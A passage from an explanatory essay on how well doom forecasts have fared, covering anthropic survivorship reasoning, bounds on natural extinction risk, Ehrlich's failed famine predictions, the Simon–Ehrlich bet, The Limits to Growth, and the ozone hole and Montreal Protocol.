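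Crisford's example of Russian roulette supports this. There are two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, even though you could not have observed your own death. If you have to play again, you are better off keeping the same gun. Players who keep it survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about once in a thousand for players who switch.

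A better reply is that there may be many inhabited planets, in which case somebody was bound to survive somewhere. Crisford agrees that this can restore the effect, but only if we reason as though we were picked at random from observers at the same stage of their planet's history as us. This is a very particular reference class, and it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. Alexander thought the assumption was about as weird as the ones behind other puzzles of this kind.

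With a less unusual reference class, the effect is small at most. Two readers worked out an example in the discussion of Thomas's paper that followed Rose (2024), a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In their example, the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and people survive the first year. With one planet, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 36% under both of the main theories of how to reason about one's own existence. With two planets, it falls to 36% under one theory and 39% under the other. It would have stayed at 50% if survival were no evidence. Lukas Finnveden, who proposed the two planets, ended up doubting that the effect is ever large.

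The critics have the stronger argument. If they are right, humanity has outlived a hundred dated predictions of extinction, and that is evidence that such predictions are rarely true. The evidence is limited, as it is for any event nobody has seen, because we can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from no risk using a hundred failures alone. Even an observer who would survive our extinction would face this limit.

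Most of the predictions that sceptics cite concern survivable disasters, for which *Q* is practically 1, so the formula reduces to *P* / (1 − *P* + *P*) = *P*. Even someone who fully accepts the survivorship effect therefore has to count the failure of those predictions at full weight.

### How often nature would cause extinction

For extinction from natural causes, we have a much longer record than the list of predictions, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper bound on the total risk from natural causes, including any nobody has thought of.

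If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard a risk that high as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival is about 10%, so the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago, that limit becomes 1 in 870,000.

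They tested whether the survivorship effect could have misled them. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any scientists will find a long past behind them. In their main model, science arises by a single lucky step. Even if that step is extremely unlikely, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would find a short past. The limits fail only if early science is practically impossible. Thomas argues that the correction wasn't needed, but both sides accept the original figures.

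Other evidence is consistent with them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The limits also show why it is risky to extend Steinhardt's pattern as far as human extinction. If an event that killed twice as many people were always half as likely, extinction would have a chance of about 1 in 5,000 a year, and humanity would have had practically no chance of lasting 200,000 years.

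None of this limits the risk from things our ancestors didn't face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. By his estimate, if only 1 nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

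The limits still help in judging dangers that are partly natural. Suppose someone warns that new diseases have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity. Since the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 870,000, modern life must have made such diseases at least 14 times and perhaps 870 times more dangerous. Air travel might explain some of that increase, and the person giving the warning would need to show how much.

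## Why the overpopulation forecasts failed

Counting failed warnings doesn't explain why they failed. The overpopulation forecasts are a good place to look for the reasons because the forecasters set out a chain of causes, some gave dates, and there are good figures on population and food for the years since.

### From Malthus to Ehrlich

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus, in *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798), argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food grows only arithmetically, by the same amount. Malthus took 25 years as the time in which a population could double. If population and food both start at 1, they grow like this:

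| Years | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 512 |
| Food | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Real populations can't outgrow their food like this, so something must hold them back. Malthus thought it was partly late marriage and mostly misery, such as hunger and disease. He assumed sexual desire would stay as strong as ever, and that births would follow from it. He gave no date for a catastrophe because he believed population growth was already straining the food supply and keeping the poor close to subsistence.

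Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, turned the idea into a forecast with dates in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Ehrlich began with falling death rates in poor countries. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, spraying DDT against malarial mosquitoes helped to halve the death rate in less than ten years. Birth rates had stayed high, so the world's population was doubling about every 37 years. Food production in poor countries had stopped keeping up with population growth in about 1958, and about 40% of their people were under 15 and would soon have children of their own. Ehrlich concluded that either the birth rate would fall or the death rate would rise, and that it was too late to prevent large famines.

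The physicist Heinz von Foerster had made a different forecast in 1960. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recounts that von Foerster expected human ingenuity to keep most people fed. He thought population would therefore grow faster and faster and become infinite on November 13, 2026, so our descendants would be "squeezed to death".

### The predictions and what happened

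Ehrlich wrote that "the next nine years will probably tell the story". He also quoted two experts on India, Raymond Ewell and Louis Bean, whose forecasts are precise enough to check. The outcomes below come from UN and Indian government statistics and from historians' estimates of famine deaths.

| Prediction in *The Population Bomb* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In the 1970s, "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" | Famines killed a few million people, many of them in Bangladesh and Cambodia |
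| Nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate | The rate fell from about 13 deaths per thousand people a year to about 8 today |
| India will not be self-sufficient in food by 1971, if ever | Grain imports fell from about 10 million tons in 1966 to 2 million in 1971, rose again after a drought, and had nearly ended by 1980 |
| Indian grain output will probably stay between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years (Bean) | About 94, 99 and 108 million tons in the next three years |
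| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 (Ewell) | India added nearly that many, with no famine on the scale Ehrlich expected |

The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and has about 8.3 billion now, according to UN figures that DeGeurin cites. Over the same period, the average food supply rose from roughly 2,300 to nearly 3,000 calories per person per day.

An average can rise while the poorest go hungry, so hunger has to be measured separately. UN News (2026) reports that 645 million people, or 7.8% of humanity, faced hunger in 2025, down from 8.1% in 2024. At a briefing on the report, a United Nations speaker gave a range of 608 to 696 million. Africa had 309 million hungry people, more than any other continent. Ehrlich's 1968 estimate that at least half of humanity was undernourished or malnourished isn't comparable, because it included people with badly balanced diets.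 The UN estimates that about a third of people in developing countries went hungry around 1970. Hunger was therefore an enormous problem, but it became much less common as the population more than doubled.

### The chain, link by link

Ehrlich was right about the first link, continued population growth. A population of 3.5 billion that doubled every 37 years would have reached 4.4 billion by 1980, almost exactly the actual number. His forecast for the 1970s therefore failed only because of the links about food.

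The claim that birth rates would stay high failed later. If the population had kept growing at its 1968 rate, there would now be about 10.4 billion people, 2 billion more than there are. Ehrlich mocked "professional optimists" who welcomed each dip in the birth rate, comparing them to someone who mistakes a slightly milder December night for the start of spring. One of his worst cases was Colombia, where the population was doubling every 22 years. Our World in Data's *Data Insights* gives Colombia's fertility rate as 6.4 births per woman in 1950 and 1.6 in 2023, the same as in France. In China the rate fell from 5.8 to 1. Ehrlich later attributed the worldwide decline to better education and new jobs for women, easier access to contraception, and the rising cost of a large family (see The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*).

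Falling fertility also made von Foerster's forecast wrong. His formula put the world's population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. This gives about 7 billion people for 2000, not far above the true figure of just over 6 billion, but about 26 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The curve had fitted centuries of data, but it was far off within twenty years because it assumed that growth would keep speeding up.

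Crop yields were the link that mattered most in the 1970s. Plant breeders had developed short, stiff varieties of wheat and rice that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1967 and 1971. World cereal yields now exceed 4 tonnes per hectare, compared with less than 2 in 1968. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties and called them a hopeful sign, but wrote that "we're not even in a position to evaluate the true potential" of them. That was a fair description of the uncertainty, but it is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that hundreds of millions would starve.

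Trade weakened the next link, between a country's poor harvest and hunger there. In 1966 the United States sent India 9 million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop. Ehrlich correctly warned that such shipments couldn't grow without limit, but he also called most rich countries overpopulated because they did not grow all their own food. By that standard Japan has been overpopulated for decades, yet its people are among the healthiest in the world.

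The last step in the forecasts, from scarce food to mass death, was also too simple. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and they could not afford rice. The worst famine of the twentieth century, in China from 1959 to 1961, resulted largely from government policy. Population growth can make a country more vulnerable, but it is a poor predictor of where and when people starve.

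### Whether the Green Revolution averted a disaster

People call the spread of the new wheat and rice the Green Revolution. If breeders and governments acted because of the warnings, the warnings may have helped avert a disaster, as with some of the Y2K repairs.

*The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968, too late for Ehrlich to have prompted the work on new wheat and rice varieties. The Rockefeller Foundation's wheat programme in Mexico began in 1943, and in 1966 the first of the famous rice varieties came out and India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed wheat. An older and broader fear of hunger in Asia moved the foundations and governments that paid for the work, and two bad Indian harvests in 1965 and 1966 made it urgent.

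Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, and the Green Revolution doesn't excuse it, because he said the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A milder warning, that hunger in poor countries would get much worse unless yields rose quickly, was more accurate. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had 13–14% fewer calories each by 2000. That would have been a disaster for the poorest, though probably a much smaller one than Ehrlich described. "Averted disaster" seems the right label for the milder warning, with moderate confidence.

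### Ehrlich's defence and the critics

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defended it in "The Population Bomb Revisited" (2009). They argued that it had drawn attention to a real problem and that its worst flaw was being too optimistic, since few people in 1968 knew about dangers such as climate change. Critics often quoted its stories of future wars and plagues as failed predictions. The Ehrlichs replied that the book had presented these as scenarios and said none would come true as written. They conceded that the timing was badly off and that they had underestimated how resilient the world was.

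The point about scenarios is fair, but it doesn't apply to the famines of the 1970s, which the book's prologue predicts directly and unconditionally. The point about optimism replaces one mechanism with another. Climate change may be very dangerous, but the evidence for that has to come from climate science, and it can't make a failed forecast about food correct.

The economist Peter Klein (2009), in *Department of They Just Don't Get It*, called Ehrlich "unrepentant". Klein attributed three predictions to Ehrlich's book (exhausted resources, exponential population growth and falling living standards) and wrote that none had come true. This is slightly overstated, because population kept growing at close to the predicted rate for years. The blog MasterResource put the book in a long series of "Malthusian scares" and treated more recent fears about pollution and climate change as part of the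 same record of failed predictions. This argument from the record works only if the new fears share the faults of the old ones.

Others object more to the policies Ehrlich supported. When a leading scientific journal called him a "visionary" after his death, Demsas (2026) complained in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the tribute left out his support for compulsory sterilisation in India. This objection is separate from whether his forecast was right, but a wrong forecast can do a lot of harm if governments act on it.

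### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is often listed with Ehrlich's book among the failed prophecies, but its four authors made a different kind of claim. They were a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, simulated population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution, and how they affected one another.

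*The Limits to Growth* reported runs of a world model under different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how the world worked, growing industry used up resources until industrial output and then population collapsed during the twenty-first century. When the resources were doubled, pollution caused the collapse instead. With early limits on births and industrial growth, the model settled into a steady state. The book presented the runs as general patterns of behaviour, not as forecasts for particular years.

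Critics who say the book predicted that the world would run out of metals by the 1990s are usually thinking of a table that illustrated exponential growth. In that table, known copper reserves would last 21 years if consumption kept growing, or 48 years if there was five times as much copper. These figures can't be read as a countdown because "reserves" are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when the price rises or prospectors find more ore.

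Two later studies compared the model with data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of figures matched the standard run fairly well. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The steady state scenario matched worst. The closest matches were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

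The data can't yet show that collapse is coming, although some press reports took Herrington's study as confirmation. The two best-fitting scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so data from earlier years fit both. A scenario can also track decades of growth correctly and still be wrong about what follows, as von Foerster's curve was. In 1973, a group at the University of Sussex found that the collapse disappears if resource discovery, recycling and pollution control each improve by a percent or two every year. The central assumption is therefore how quickly people adapt, and it is too early to judge whether *The Limits to Growth* was right.

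### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that a growing population would make resources cheaper in the long run, because more people would have more ideas. In 1980 he invited anyone who disagreed to choose raw materials and a date, and to bet on the price. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes the terms of the bet. It covered $200 worth of each of five metals at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. If the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

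Ehrlich was unmoved, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well. Donella Meadows (1991), who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, described the competing explanations for the outcome in a newspaper column. Some people credited technology, since fibre-optic cables were replacing copper wire and plastic was replacing tin. Others credited luck, because the oil crisis had pushed metal prices to a peak just as the bet began. Others thought price was the wrong measure, and that Ehrlich should have bet on something physical, such as the quality of the ore being mined. Meadows suspected that all of these explanations were partly right.

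### What the re-runs found

Several economists have asked who would have won in other decades. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested the same five metals over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst periods for him.

The 61.6% figure favors Ehrlich, but it is weak evidence of any tendency for prices to rise because the periods overlap, which is the problem of copies again. The decade from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the decade from 1951 to 1961, so the 99 results amount to only about ten independent ones. A fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38% of the time.

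The answer also depends on how people measure the price. Pooley and Tupy, in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, divided each price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to find how many hours of work the basket cost. By that measure, Simon won 54.2% of the decades, or 69.9% when they left out years in which the United States was at war. They left those years out because the original contract cancelled the bet in case of war, but that clause applied only to the closing date, and they removed 37 years. Those included years of the "War on Terror", when China's growth was making metals expensive. Measuring prices in hours of work also changes the question, because a price in hours can fall when workers become more productive, even if metals are no easier to obtain.

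Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), considered what each man could have known in 1980 and concluded that a careful choice of metals should have made Ehrlich the favourite. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, extended the comparison to 2024 and found that only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980 (the tungsten figures stop in 2019), while an index of 42 commodities was lower. Kirchner concluded that the winner depends on the period and the basket.

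A single bet is therefore a poor test of either theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of such a basket falls in 55% of decades if Simon is right about resources and in 40% if Ehrlich is. Simon's win then has a likelihood ratio of 55 / 40, or about 1.4. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should have become only 58% confident in Simon's, though many commentators treated his win as proof.

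The long-run trend is better evidence. Our World in Data found that the real prices of the five metals have mostly fluctuated around the same level since 1900, while annual world output grew 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. If growing demand were exhausting these metals, their prices should have climbed by now. Ehrlich could also have won the bet and still been wrong about famine, since the bet covered only metals. The same article points out that this was an odd choice, because much of his work was about food.

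Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet in 1995, on a list of environmental indicators, but Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Kirchner describes the later results on the Ehrlich–Schneider list as mixed. The results on Simon's measures were much clearer, according to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. For example, average life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Each side had picked the indicators on which it expected to do well, much as people do with reference classes.

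### The missing response

The forecasters whose predictions failed all traced how growth leads to scarcity but gave too little weight to what people do when something becomes scarce or expensive. Simon listed four responses to a higher price: people use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. He expected these to bring the price down again, often below where it started. Birth rates fell mostly because parents responded to schools, jobs and contraception, not to scarcity. A forecaster who extends the old birth rate into the future misses that response too.

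Small responses can reverse such a forecast. If population grows by 2% a year and harvests by 1%, food per person falls by about 9% in ten years, and a country already short of food is in serious trouble. If harvests grow by 2.5% instead, food per person rises by 5%. Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth, but an error of a percentage point or two in the growth of harvests made the difference between famine and improvement.

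His book also discusses the responses that proved him wrong, the new seeds and the fall in birth rates that comes with industrialisation, but he judged that they would come too late. Anyone who issues a warning therefore has to estimate how quickly adaptation could happen, not just mention it.

Adaptation isn't automatic, though. Farmers grew more wheat because someone would pay for it, and mining companies looked for copper for the same reason. After losing the bet, Ehrlich said that metal prices were a minor point and that he worried most about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do to it. Nobody buys or sells that capacity, so no price rises as it runs down. Simon's four responses may therefore not begin until someone measures the damage and persuades governments to act.

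## Why the ozone warning held up

The ozone layer has no market price. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 30 km up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy part of this layer. Their chemistry was right, but the forecasts scientists based on it kept changing and missed the worst of the damage.

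### Molina and Rowland's mechanism

CFCs consist of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers liked them because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland asked what happens to such a stable gas after it escapes, and worked out this chain:

1. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere. They don't dissolve in rain, and the ultraviolet light that could split them doesn't reach that far down.
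2. Over many years, air currents carry them up into the stratosphere.
3. There, strong ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules.
4. Each chlorine atom destroys ozone through a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule, so it acts as a catalyst.

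The cycle stops when the chlorine forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate. Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they hold chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone. A reservoir can release its chlorine again, and by the usual estimate one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

Because CFCs last so long, the damage also lags far behind the releases. Suppose people release a million tons a year of a gas that lasts 100 years on average, roughly the lifetime of one of the two main CFCs. The amount in the air will eventually level off at 100 million tons, but after ten years it is only about 9.5 million. The lack of visible damage in 1974 was therefore weak evidence against the theory. If people then stop all releases, 61% of the gas will still be in the air fifty years later. "Fix on failure",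 which worked for many computers in 2000, would therefore have been a very bad plan for the ozone layer.

### What scientists could test early

Scientists could check several of these links within a few years, without waiting for any ozone to disappear.

The British scientist James Lovelock had already tested by accident whether CFCs persist in the lower atmosphere. On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found a CFC everywhere he measured, in roughly the amount that factories had produced up to then, which meant that hardly any of it was breaking down. Lovelock wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". In 1975 researchers sent balloons into the stratosphere and found that CFCs became scarcer with height, much as they should if ultraviolet light was splitting them. In 1976 the chemist James Anderson began measuring chlorine monoxide with instruments dropped from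 high-altitude balloons. His measurements were the strongest early evidence, because chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine attacks ozone.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told the US Congress in 1974 that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The company argued that so far there was only a theory, and that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. This was true and remained true for about ten years.

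Other objections were easier to answer. Industry representatives suggested that volcanoes release far more chlorine than CFCs do. Volcanoes do release a lot, but mostly as hydrogen chloride, which dissolves in water, so rain removes nearly all of it before it reaches the stratosphere. Sceptics also proposed that some unknown process was destroying CFCs lower down. This objection mattered because such a process would have broken the first link, but researchers looked in the oceans, soil and desert sand and found nothing that removed much.

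### The changing estimates

The early tests supported the mechanism, but they didn't settle how much ozone it would destroy. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated this four times in eight years. Each figure is the eventual loss of ozone worldwide if people kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate:

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
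| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mostly because chemists measured reaction rates more accurately. The models contained more than a hundred reactions, many of which affect how much chlorine stays in the reservoirs. In 1977 chemists found that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds was about forty times faster than they had thought. That meant more chlorine would leave the reservoirs, and the predicted ozone loss more than doubled. Later measurements of other reactions brought it down again.

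Rowland himself caused one of the early changes. Shortly before the 1976 report, he and his colleagues realised that chlorine nitrate lasted longer than they had assumed and could hold a lot of chlorine. The predicted loss almost vanished in some quick calculations, and the Academy delayed its report to investigate. The report said that governments would almost certainly have to restrict CFCs but could wait up to two years for better data.

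The forecasters said from the start that they didn't know how large the ozone loss would be, and the Academy's first report gave a range of 2–20%. All the later estimates stayed within that range, even though the estimate had fallen by about three quarters in five years and a sceptic in 1984 could reasonably have said that the problem was going away.

The lowest estimate was also too low. In 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the panel's is for one region and the estimate is for the whole world. Still, the region had already lost about as much ozone as the estimate had predicted for many decades later.

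### The Antarctic hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported on nearly thirty years of measurements at Halley Bay in Antarctica. October ozone there had averaged about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s but had fallen to about 200 by 1984. At ground level, 100 Dobson units of pure ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick (NOAA 2026), so the ozone had thinned from about three millimetres to two. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

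A NASA satellite had been recording the same ozone loss for years. Its software flagged very low readings as possible errors, and the scientists had not finished checking them when Farman's team published. The readings looked like an instrument fault because no model had predicted values that low.

The models had treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases. Over Antarctica in winter it also contains thin clouds of ice and frozen acid, and in 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues, Rowland among them, proposed that the surfaces of the cloud particles were the missing factor. The chemistry works like this:

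1. In the dark of winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex cuts off the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough (about −78 °C) for the clouds to form.
2. On the cloud particles, the two reservoirs react with each other and release chlorine gas: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, so there is little nitrogen left in the air to turn chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.
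3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone.

One problem remained, because Molina and Rowland's second reaction requires free oxygen atoms, and these are scarce at the height of the hole. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described a cycle that doesn't need them. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, and sunlight breaks up the pair:

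ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms are then free again. In this way chlorine can destroy nearly all the ozone at some heights within a few weeks.

The original forecast was wrong about the location, height, season and speed of the worst ozone loss. The models had predicted a slow loss of a few per cent, mostly about 40 km up, but the hole formed at around half that height. However, the first three steps in the causal chain were correct, and the chlorine in the hole came mainly from CFCs.

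Ehrlich's overpopulation forecast was too gloomy because his model left out much of what people would do about scarcity, while the ozone models were too optimistic because they left out polar stratospheric clouds. An incomplete mechanism is a reason to be less certain of a forecast, but we need to know more to judge whether the forecast is too gloomy or too optimistic.

### The flights of 1987

The cloud theory had two main rivals. Some scientists thought that changed winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, in which case the air over Antarctica should have been rising. Others blamed the sun, whose activity had peaked around 1980 and could have created extra nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. If they were right, there should have been unusually large amounts of active nitrogen compounds. The cloud theory predicted very little active nitrogen and a great deal of chlorine monoxide.

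In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew two research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile to find out. One, a converted spy plane called the ER-2, carried a single pilot into the vortex at about 18 km. It also carried an instrument from James Anderson's group, by then at Harvard, that measured chlorine monoxide.

Instruments on the flights measured at least a hundred times as much chlorine monoxide inside the vortex as at the same height farther north. Active nitrogen was scarce, and there was no sign of the rising air. In late August chlorine monoxide was already abundant, but ozone was still close to normal. By 16 September ozone had fallen steeply, and the drops along the flight path occurred where chlorine monoxide jumped. Even small rises in one matched small dips in the other.

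The chlorine monoxide appeared before the ozone disappeared, which suggested that the correlation didn't simply come from a third factor, such as the cold. Chemists also calculated how fast that much chlorine monoxide should destroy ozone, and the result accounted for most of the loss. After this, few atmospheric scientists doubted that chlorine was the cause.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to restrict these chemicals, on 16 September 1987, the same day as that flight. The negotiators therefore agreed before they had the decisive evidence. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty wasn't based on the Antarctic hole, because nobody could yet say what caused it. The negotiators acted on the original mechanism and on forecasts of a gradual worldwide loss.

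The first version of the treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising even with that cut. In early March 1988 DuPont was still refusing to stop making CFCs, but it changed its mind within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and in 2010 for developing ones. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

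Companies found substitutes faster than many of them had said was possible. Electronics firms, for example, began to clean circuit boards with water or with solvents made from citrus peel. Julian Simon was right about substitutes in this case too, but companies looked for them mainly because of the law and the prospect of more laws.

### The world avoided

Quiggin compared countries that protected their computers with countries that didn't. Nobody can do the same for the ozone layer because all countries share one atmosphere, so scientists have used computer models to simulate a world without the treaty.

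Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere published the best-known simulation in 2009, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that ozone-depleting substances kept increasing by 3% a year, about half the growth rate of the early 1970s. Compared with 1980, the model gave these results:

| Date | Simulated result |
|---|---|
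| 2020 | The world has lost 17% of its ozone |
| 2050s | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
| 2060 | Sunburn-causing ultraviolet light in the northern summer has more than doubled at middle latitudes |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67% of its ozone |

The same cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica causes the sudden collapse over the tropics. As ozone disappears and air circulation changes, the tropical stratosphere cools enough for similar reactions to occur there.

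A simulation like this can show what follows from known chemistry if the chemicals keep increasing. There is good reason to trust the chemistry, because models of this type roughly reproduce measured ozone when given the real history of CFC releases. But that tests them only at past chlorine levels. A quantity growing 3% a year becomes about ten times as large between 1987 and 2065, so the later results are a long extrapolation, and a model that missed the clouds in 1984 could have other gaps.

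The simulation also can't show that people would have let this happen. At 1% growth, the quantity would only double by 2065. American shoppers were buying fewer sprays even before the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and a doubling of sunburn would surely have moved some governments to act. The 67% figure depends on nobody ever responding, the same assumption that made the famine forecasts wrong. That assumption is more defensible here because the response would have come late and CFCs last so long, but 67% is still an extreme case.

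Simulations of shorter periods depend less on such assumptions. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues used the real weather up to 2013 and changed only the chemicals. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

The ozone case is rightly graded an "averted disaster", and the evidence for that grade is much stronger than for most of the Y2K repairs. The hole opened before governments restricted CFCs worldwide, so nobody has to rely on the preparedness paradox to explain a lack of visible damage. We can be very confident that the ozone loss would have become much worse without the restrictions, but less confident about how much worse. The Academy warned of skin cancer and damage to crops and sea life, not the end of humanity. The case therefore shows that people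 can correctly predict serious harm from a mechanism, but not that anyone has correctly predicted doom from one.

Ozone warnings could still be wrong after the chemistry was settled. In February 1992, NASA scientists found record levels of chlorine monoxide in the far north and warned that an ozone hole might open over populated areas that spring. The Arctic air warmed early, and no such hole appeared.

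### The recovery so far

If chlorine from CFCs caused the hole, the hole should shrink as the chlorine declines. This test is slow and still under way. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that chlorine and bromine from ozone-depleting substances peaked over Antarctica around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of 2026.

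A single season's ozone hole proves little, as the last two years show. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s. The ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Chlorine levels hardly changed between the two seasons. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, and *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* names wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle as other factors that affect the hole.

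Weather affects the ozone hole from year to year, so neither the encouraging result in 2025 nor the discouraging one in 2026 shows by itself whether the treaty worked. A better comparison holds the weather constant. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger with as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. This small "world avoided" calculation is fairly safe because it uses only chemical levels that have already occurred. Newman also points out that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, as expected during a recovery.

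People can still slow the recovery. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the effect up to then was probably very small, but that in one scenario the hole's recovery would be delayed by about two years.

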